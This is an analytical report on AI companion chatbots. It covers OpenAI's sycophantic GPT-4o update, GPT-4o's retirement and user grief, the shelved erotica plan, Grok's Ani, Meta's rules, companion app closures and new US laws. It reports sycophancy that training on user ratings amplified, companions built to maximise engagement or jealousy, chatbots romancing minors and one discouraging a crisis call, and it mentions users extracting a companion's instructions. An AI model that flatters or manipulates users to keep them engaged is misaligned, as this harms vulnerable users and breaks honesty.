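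A week later, OpenAI described the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first trains an update to imitate ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them on measures such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

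Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In a made-up example, someone shows the chatbot a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the main measure and 5 for expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. It still scores higher if one change to the training raises that share to 35%. If a second change raises the share to 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, although a test of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

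Luka had trained Replika on thumbs-up ratings years earlier, and Chai had trained its reward model on whether users kept talking. OpenAI's account adds to those cases because the company itself said that user ratings had "likely" amplified a shift towards behaviour it didn't want.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety checks and a small A/B test, but none of them measured sycophancy. The evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, as one would expect with a sycophantic model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call". Its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy.

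By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People had used the flattering version for less than a week, probably too little time for many to grow attached to it.

OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in its account of the update. Its A/B tests measured how much people used each version as well as how they rated it, so a model that kept people talking could have looked better. OpenAI doesn't say how much usage counted, so a commercial motive for the update is an inference. The company promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests looked good. It also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

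### GPT-4o removed and brought back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the better model and listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among its improvements. Some of the coolness that users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion found in the new model was therefore probably intentional.

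Users protested immediately, and on 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Four days later OpenAI restored it for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it, according to Willison (2025). The Plus plan cost $20 a month, as VentureBeat reported, so people who had talked to GPT-4o for free now had to pay to get it back.

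Altman said that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. In a longer post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to remove the old models suddenly, but he mentioned only the people who needed them for work.

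The title of TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* links the reversal to lost subscribers, but nobody seems to have published a count of cancellations. Restoring the model only for paying users could have been a way to keep them or to save computing power. Altman gave the second reason for limiting another old model, GPT-4.5, to the $200 plan.

The first complaints about GPT-5 also had a technical cause. ChatGPT was supposed to switch automatically between faster and more capable versions of the model. Altman said this switching had been broken for part of the rollout, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some users who asked for GPT-4o at that time may just have wanted a chatbot that worked properly.

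### What attached users said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye to Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid".

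The remark about Rui is a clear case of identity discontinuity. ChatGPT and the user's account were still there, but the user saw Rui as part of the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August. In one, a Japanese user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning.

These posts show what kinds of loss people felt but not how common they were. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people write public posts partly for effect, especially when they are campaigning to change a company's mind.

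Lai also found a second grievance, about having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Of 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made claims about rights, though the sample is too small to establish much. If the two grievances are largely separate, a company could calm some of the anger by keeping the old model as an option, as Kuyda recommended after the revolts over Replika. This would do little for people who can't afford the old model.

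### GPT-4o's retirement

Even subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it could pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whatever the user had chosen. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen partway through a conversation that turned to "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but it meant that someone who used GPT-4o as a confidant might be switched to another model just when the conversation became personal.

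On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and move its users to another model. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but subscribers got 15 days, compared with the nearly four weeks Character.AI had given its teenage users.

When OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it gave two reasons. It had used feedback from the model's admirers to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

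That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers in March 2026, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). If OpenAI meant 0.1% of all weekly users, the group was 900,000 people, more than three times the number Reuters reported were paying for Replika in early 2023. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so it would be fairer to say that the group was nearly 2% of subscribers. The true number may be lower, because OpenAI may have meant 0.1% of daily users, who are fewer.

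Safety may have been another reason. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted. His opinion isn't company policy, but it is consistent with OpenAI's earlier concern about emotional reliance. Running fewer models also saves money, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

Users who moved to one of the warmer replacements could lose that model too. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so users with technical skills could try to rebuild a companion there. But Wu points out that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, before many of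 the conversations that users wanted to continue.

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the model's retirement. About 23,000 of them included a reason for keeping it.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
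| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so committed campaigners shaped the results. Still, only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Most campaigners wanted OpenAI to change its decision.

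Days before the retirement, Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more, according to Fortune (2026).

### Erotica for verified adults

While OpenAI was trying to make people less emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, it was also preparing to allow sexual content. It had been considering this since at least May 2024, when a policy document said the company was exploring whether it could "responsibly" allow sexual and other adult material, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said this did not mean OpenAI was trying to create "AI porn".

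In August 2025 Altman still cited the absence of such features as evidence of restraint. He said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted products that could "juice growth or revenue" but would be "very misaligned" with its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said "we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). PC Gamer reported that he also predicted that other companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" and said that OpenAI would not.

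Two months later he announced "erotica for verified adults". This did not strictly contradict his earlier position, since the plan was for text only, without an avatar, images or voice. OpenAI never launched the feature.

| Date | Status of the plan |
| --- | --- |
| 14 October 2025 | Altman announces it for December |
| By early 2026 | OpenAI has moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones it again, without a new date |
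| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI puts it on hold indefinitely |
| September 2026 | Still no launch date |

In the announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, Altman first argued that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less enjoyable for the many users without mental health problems. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the age limits on films. According to Fortune (2025), he added that giving adults freedom in how they use AI was an important part of OpenAI's mission. On this view, ChatGPT's purpose was whatever adults wanted, so adding erotica did not change it. Shazeer had made much the same argument for Character.AI, but he refused to include pornography.

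#### The advisers' objections

On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside researchers to help define "healthy interactions with AI" (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). In January 2026, it briefed the council on its plan to allow erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that the members objected unanimously. They argued that erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

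The concern about minors was well founded. At one point, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages from their behaviour classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Roughly 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to adult mode.

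Some OpenAI staff objected too. The company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about the plan. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false", according to TechRadar.

#### Why OpenAI stopped

In early March, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", including ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. In the same statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, the spokesperson repeated that adults should be treated like adults. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, a reason close to what the council had said in January.

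The engineers also had trouble building the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such content to the training data, the models produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports this and adds that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

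The evidence of a commercial motive is stronger for the retreat than for the original plan. Zilan Qian, who surveyed companion platforms, told O'Brien that erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". Axios notes that Altman's announcement followed reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Both are outsiders' inferences. Altman came closest to admitting a commercial motive in his podcast remark, which shows that he knew sexual products could raise revenue but not that this was why he changed his mind.

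Comparing OpenAI with Replika helps explain the investors' view. If erotica had attracted a million more ChatGPT subscribers, OpenAI's consumer subscribers would have increased by 2%, while the same number would have multiplied Replika's 2023 paying users by five. OpenAI could therefore drop erotica and concentrate on business customers, but Luka, which makes Replika, could hardly give up romance.

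In September 2026 the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a launch since, so as of early December 2026 the project is on hold, though the company has not publicly abandoned it.

For teenagers, OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it began giving every user it identified as under 18 a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested this version and found that the safeguards did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). An adult mode would also depend on OpenAI's ability to tell teenagers from adults.

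### Grok's paid companions

Elon Musk's company xAI says its mission is to understand the universe, and Musk has promoted its assistant, Grok, as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young woman whom Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) describes as wearing lingerie and a corset. At launch the companions were for subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month.

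Ani kept an affection score for each user, which rose when the user talked to her in ways the character was written to like. A high score unlocked more revealing clothes and more explicit conversation. XiaoIce's virtual partners already had levels of intimacy, but xAI made sexual content the reward. Users got the app to reveal Ani's instructions, which were to act as a jealous, codependent girlfriend.

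xAI wrote jealousy into the character and built the score. This is unusually direct evidence of what the character was designed to do, which was hard to establish for Replika and for the apps in the farewell study.

The age controls were weak at launch. Time magazine reported that users could open Ani even in the app's kids mode, and the newsletter Platformer noted that Apple's App Store rated Grok suitable for ages 12 and up.

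Since then xAI has added a male companion and extended sexual content to other parts of Grok. PC Gamer mentions a "spicy" mode for generating images and video, which critics said produced sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that people also used Grok to make sexual images of other real people, including children, which drew worldwide condemnation.

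xAI's sale of the companions is a documented fact. That it created them in order to sell subscriptions is an inference, though an easy one, since it put them behind a paywall from the first day. Musk has offered a different justification, predicting in August 2025 that AI companions would raise the birth rate and saying that xAI would program them to do so. He gave no evidence for this, and a girlfriend who is always available and jealous of other women seems an unlikely way to achieve it. It also has little to do with seeking the truth about the universe.

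### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and chatbot characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

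Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, conceded that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. It is hard to see how a rule that so many departments had approved could be inconsistent with company policy, though a mistake is possible, since the people who approved such a long document may not have read every example. The document set the limits of what was acceptable rather than describing ideal replies, so it doesn't show that Meta wanted its chatbots to romance children.

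Pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, may explain why the limits were so loose. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this account. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal had reported similar pressure and had found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but afterwards restricted such role-play for those accounts.

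Unlike xAI, Meta did not charge for romance. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has a reason to want long and revealing conversations. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see, starting that December in most countries. But no published evidence shows that Meta wrote its rules on romance with advertising in mind, and the reported complaints about boring chatbots concern engagement rather than income.

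Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. That autumn, Meta, OpenAI and others introduced further age restrictions and parental controls. At the same time, O'Brien reports, the industry was lobbying against a California bill that would have kept minors away from chatbots likely to engage in sexual conversations. The governor vetoed the bill in October, calling it too broad.

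In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, with protections for their age. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s two months earlier, but it had no general assistant to offer them. A lonely teenager can confide in an assistant as easily as in a character, so the protections depend largely on whether the assistant still behaves as Meta trained it to when the conversation turns personal, and on whether Meta knows the user's age.

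## Pi, Woebot, Soulmate, Moxie and Dot: companions that closed or changed direction

Pi, Woebot, Soulmate, Moxie and Dot came from much smaller companies than OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which could each add or drop companionship without endangering the company. Four of the five products had closed by the end of 2025, and the owner of the fifth, Pi, had turned to business customers. Unlike Replika, none of them seems to have started with another purpose and later sold romance, though many people used Soulmate for romance.

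| Product | Stated purpose | Main source of money | What happened | Reason given | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pi | Supportive conversation | Investors | Leaders left for Microsoft in March 2024 | No effective business model | Unclear |
| Woebot | Help with anxiety and similar problems | Investors | App closed on 30 June 2025 | Cost of regulatory approval | Closed |
| Soulmate | Companionship | Subscriptions | App closed around the end of September 2023 | Business reasons, after a sale | Closed |
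| Moxie | Children's social and emotional development | Robot sales and investors | Maker closed in the winter of 2024–25 | An investor withdrew | Some robots probably still work |
| Dot | A friend and companion | Investors and subscriptions | App closed on 5 October 2025 | The founders disagreed about direction | Closed |

### Pi's million users

Inflection AI released Pi in May 2023. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman demonstrated the chatbot for Fortune (2023). When the reporter mentioned a pressing deadline, Pi expressed sympathy, asked about the work and offered to help meet it. Inflection had trained Pi to keep its replies short, partly to make it less likely to stray from its guardrails.

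Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). By the following March, about a million people a day were using its chatbot Pi, but its co-founder Suleyman conceded in another Fortune (2024) report that the company had not found an effective business model. Microsoft hired him, fellow co-founder Karén Simonyan and much of the staff, and licensed Inflection's models. The deal reportedly cost $650 million, according to VentureBeat. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI less than five months later.

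The new chief executive, Sean White, capped free use of Pi that August. He said in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) that some people sent "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time. He expected the cap to save a good deal of computing power while affecting few users.

Inflection then set out to build empathetic chatbots for other businesses, and by March 2025 White was focusing on practical uses at work, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). The company kept Pi's empathetic manner but changed its purpose. A chatbot can sympathise with an angry customer as it would with a stressed user, but the business paying for it then decides what the conversation should achieve. Inflection kept Pi open when it introduced the cap, but it is unclear whether the chatbot still runs in late 2026.

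### Woebot and the cost of a medical claim

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched Woebot in 2017. It led people through scripted conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. The app was free, and the company had raised $123 million, according to New Atlas' *Therapy shock*. Scripted replies cost very little to produce, so heavy users can't have been the problem they were for Pi.

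In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical products. Meeting them had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on how to test products based on large language models.

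The reason was financial as well as regulatory, since a company with more income could have afforded to continue. In 2021 the FDA had given Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but doesn't replace it.

Under American law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company may have to prove that its chatbot works if it offers to treat depression, but usually not if it offers a friend, even if the users are equally depressed. The rule protects patients from false medical claims, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague about a product's purpose. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, kept nine people to work on something new that she intended to fall outside FDA regulation.

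### Soulmate's last week

In September 2023, Soulmate's users learned that the app would close in about a week. The company behind it had changed hands, and the closure was apparently for business reasons, Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Soulmate had only a few thousand active users. Many of them had left Replika when Luka removed erotic roleplay, and were losing a companion for the second time in about eight months.

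Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure online. She obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and asked for participants on their forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Sixty people affected by the closure took her survey.

According to Syracuse University, a few users were only disappointed by the closure, while others were deeply distraught. One man, whom the Scientific American article calls Mike, said of his companion Anne, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." Some participants described the closure as a breakup or a death. The users Banks talked to understood that the chatbot was not a person, but she summarised their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are." Many said they had subscribed after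 a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic.

Banks surveyed people while the loss was happening, whereas participants in the experiments that followed the Replika removal had to imagine it. But her 60 participants were only about 1 to 3% of a user base of a few thousand, and people who answer a request on a fan forum in an app's last days are probably among the most attached. The survey is good evidence that some people grieved intensely, but it can't establish how many did or for how long.

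Later research has the same weakness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) screened 977 papers and found only 14 studies relevant to losing a companion or seeing it altered. The evidence for anxiety, depression and withdrawal came largely from what users wrote, rather than from diagnoses or standard psychological tests. The search also excluded paywalled papers.

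According to the review, people tend to attempt a repair if a change looks reversible and to accept the loss if it looks final. Some avoid all chatbots afterwards, and others spend more time with people. Many try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. Before Soulmate closed, one user, Mike Hepp, questioned his companion Sam about herself and used the answers to recreate her in another app, Kindroid. He gave her a backstory in which a hurricane had destroyed the developers' offices, and felt that she "really has picked up where we left off". Another user asked her companion, Allur, whether she should make a copy of him. The chatbot told her not to, so she held a ritual to mourn him the day before the app closed.

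### Moxie, the robot that lost its investor

Embodied launched Moxie in 2020 as a companion robot for children aged about six to nine. The company designed it to "promote social, emotional, and cognitive development" through play, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. The Verge's *Moxie is a $1,500 robot for kids* reports that a subscription would cost $60 a month after the first year. At those prices, a family would have paid $2,940 over three years.

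By December 2024 Embodied was selling its Moxie robot for $799, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The lower price suggests that too few families would pay the original one. That month the company announced it was closing because the lead investor in a crucial funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. Moxie needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, so the robots would also stop working, probably within days. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes children saying goodbye to them.

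Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that nobody could replicate its cloud services on a home computer. Weeks later it released OpenMoxie, free software that let owners run the robot from home. The earlier answer presumably described what existed at the time, not what was technically possible.

To keep their Moxie robots working, owners had to install a final update before the servers stopped, by 30 January at the latest, and then set up OpenMoxie themselves. Embodied offered no technical support and directed questions to a Reddit forum. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* points out that many owners may have missed the update or found the setup too hard. Robots Around the House's *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie* advises second-hand buyers to check that the robot has the update, because one without it might be useless.

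### Dot and its small audience

Dot came from New Computer, a start-up founded by Sam Whitmore and the former Apple designer Jason Yuan. They launched it in 2024 as a "friend and companion" that would get to know each user, according to *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down* (Perez and Zeff, 2025). On 5 September 2025 the company announced that Dot would close a month later. AI Engineer recounts that the founders had explored moving from "personal" to "social" intelligence, then found that their visions had diverged.

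Money may have made that disagreement harder to resolve. Vaizle, a marketing software company, reports on its blog that New Computer had raised $3.7 million and charged about $12 a month for Dot. It cites an outside estimate of about 24,500 downloads on Apple phones, and Dot had no Android version. If 5% of everyone who ever downloaded the app had been paying, it would have earned about $14,700 a month, which might pay one engineer. New Computer spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands" of people, which is hard to reconcile with the download estimate.

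### What users got at the end

| Product | Notice | Refunds | What users could keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woebot | About two months | None needed, as the app was free | Their chat logs |
| Soulmate | About a week | Unclear | Whatever they copied themselves |
| Moxie | A few days, which became about seven weeks | None | The robot, if they updated it in time |
| Dot | One month | Unclear | An export of their data |

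Embodied noted that its terms of service let it stop at any time without warning, and that no law required a notice period. It offered parents a letter to help explain the closure to their children. It also said that if somebody bought the company or its assets, it would try to prioritize refunds for purchases made in the previous 30 days.

Dot's users got 30 days' notice, twice what OpenAI later gave subscribers who used GPT-4o. Notice gives people time to say goodbye and to save whatever the company lets them have. A chat log preserves the conversations, but not the model and instructions that produced the companion's replies. Hepp got further by asking Sam questions, because the answers gave him a character description to put into another app. Inflection, which was limiting Pi rather than closing it, supported a tool that it hoped would become the industry standard for exporting chatbot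 data. A common format would make moving easier, although the new chatbot might still behave quite differently.

The companies also had to decide what to do with the data they held. Woebot promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Anonymising removes names and other identifying details but doesn't necessarily delete the rest. Embodied said it would delete personal data when the company dissolved, but that a buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it. Parents would therefore have had to accept the transfer of their children's data in any sale that kept the service going.

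*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that no major platform had planned how users' relationships with companions should end. It argues that closing a companion is sometimes necessary, but becomes traumatic when the company doesn't help users with the transition. Its suggestions include reviewing the psychological impact of major updates before release, according to a forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*. The researchers worked mainly from public Reddit posts in English and have not tested their proposed designs with users.

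When a therapy chatbot closes, its users also lose a source of help. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats distress after such a withdrawal as both a possible grief reaction and a consumer protection issue. On that view, Woebot's two months of notice mattered more than its chat logs, because the notice gave people time to look for other support.

### Does a purpose last only if it pays?

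Pi seems to fit the claim that a companion keeps its purpose only if that purpose makes enough money. It had a million daily users but too little income, and its owner found other customers. Woebot, Moxie and Dot fit the claim less well. As far as the public record shows, they were still doing what their makers had promised when they shut down. A shortage of money ended Moxie and probably contributed to the end of the other two, but it didn't change their purpose first. Luka, by contrast, had found a use that people would pay for and changed Replika to sell it. The claim is therefore better at predicting whether a product survives than whether its purpose changes.

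If "pays" includes grants and investors' money, the claim is almost empty, because somebody always has to cover the costs. If it means that users or customers must cover them, Woebot is a counterexample, because it offered free help for eight years. Flourish, the well-being app whose chatbot never pressured people to stay, also had no adverts or paid extras when researchers tested it. Neither case proves that a chatbot can run indefinitely without money from users or customers.

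Companies have also ended companions for reasons that had little to do with income. Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance took the user-made characters in its assistant Doubao offline after new Chinese rules on AI. ByteDance could presumably have afforded to keep them. One woman said her life had gradually become boring without her character, and another user, who wrote stories with hers, tried to move her data elsewhere.

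Joe Braidwood, who co-founded the therapy chatbot Yara AI, said he closed it in 2025 because he had decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, 2025). In a post quoted in Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), he wrote that when someone in crisis reaches out, AI is "not just inadequate" but dangerous. A founder may prefer this explanation to a commercial one, but giving it makes it harder to sell another such product.

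Whether a companion app's purpose is profitable also depends on how much the company spends pursuing it. KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype* reports that nearly all of China's "six tigers", its leading AI start-ups, had entered the companion market by mid-2024, and that nearly half of their products had faded about a year later. One well-known app was spending more than $10 million a quarter on marketing. HiWaifu, with a small team and modest marketing, reportedly became profitable within its first year. It earned about $2.8 million in 2024. Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, took in about that much from subscriptions in its best month.

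A clinical chatbot may make money if the company also sells human help. Wysa, which uses much the same kind of therapy as Woebot, was still running in 2026 and charged for human coaching, according to AI Health Guide, though the site earns commissions from products it covers.

The clearest non-commercial case is Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. The trial included adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026) reports that symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it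 get no attention.

Therabot was still a university project in August 2026 and still served its original purpose. But it is a treatment under study and has not had to survive as a service open to everyone. During the trial, a person monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. A university can pay for that during a study, but with as many daily users as Pi had, Therabot would need thousands of paid monitors.

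## Ways to hold a companion's behaviour to its stated purpose

Few companies could pay people to monitor every conversation, as Dartmouth did for Therabot, and users need some controls that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Lawmakers, app stores and the companies themselves have introduced several, but most concern safety and disclosure, and very few limit a company's ability to change a companion's purpose.

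| Rules | Who enforces them | Main subject | Do they restrict a change of purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users, in court | Disclosure and suicide prevention | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Children's safety | Partly, through checks on major updates |
| New York's companion law | The state attorney general | Disclosure and suicide prevention | No |
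| EU AI Act | National authorities | Disclosure and harmful manipulation | Only for high-risk systems |
| China's rules on human-like AI | The internet regulator | Safety and dependence | Partly, by banning some design goals |
| US medical device law | The FDA | Safety and effectiveness | Yes, for medical uses |
| EU data protection law | Data protection authorities and users | Personal data | Only the reuse of data |

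### State laws in America

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

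The protocol is aimed at failures such as a Character.AI character trying to talk a reporter out of contacting a suicide hotline. But SB 243 would not have stopped Luka from charging for romance in 2020 or removing erotic roleplay in 2023. A company could suddenly change a chatbot from a journal to a paid romantic partner and still comply with the law.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill went further, requiring regular independent audits and reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Neither requirement is in the later version. The engagement clause would have protected adults too, and Chai could hardly have defended a reward for longer conversations under it. But the clause was so broad that, read literally, it could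 have covered improving a chatbot's memory if that made people use the chatbot more.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell users they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Users can't sue, but the attorney general can seek an injunction, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Many attached users don't need these notices to know that their companion isn't human. The Soulmate users Jaime Banks talked to knew this, and some grieved intensely anyway.

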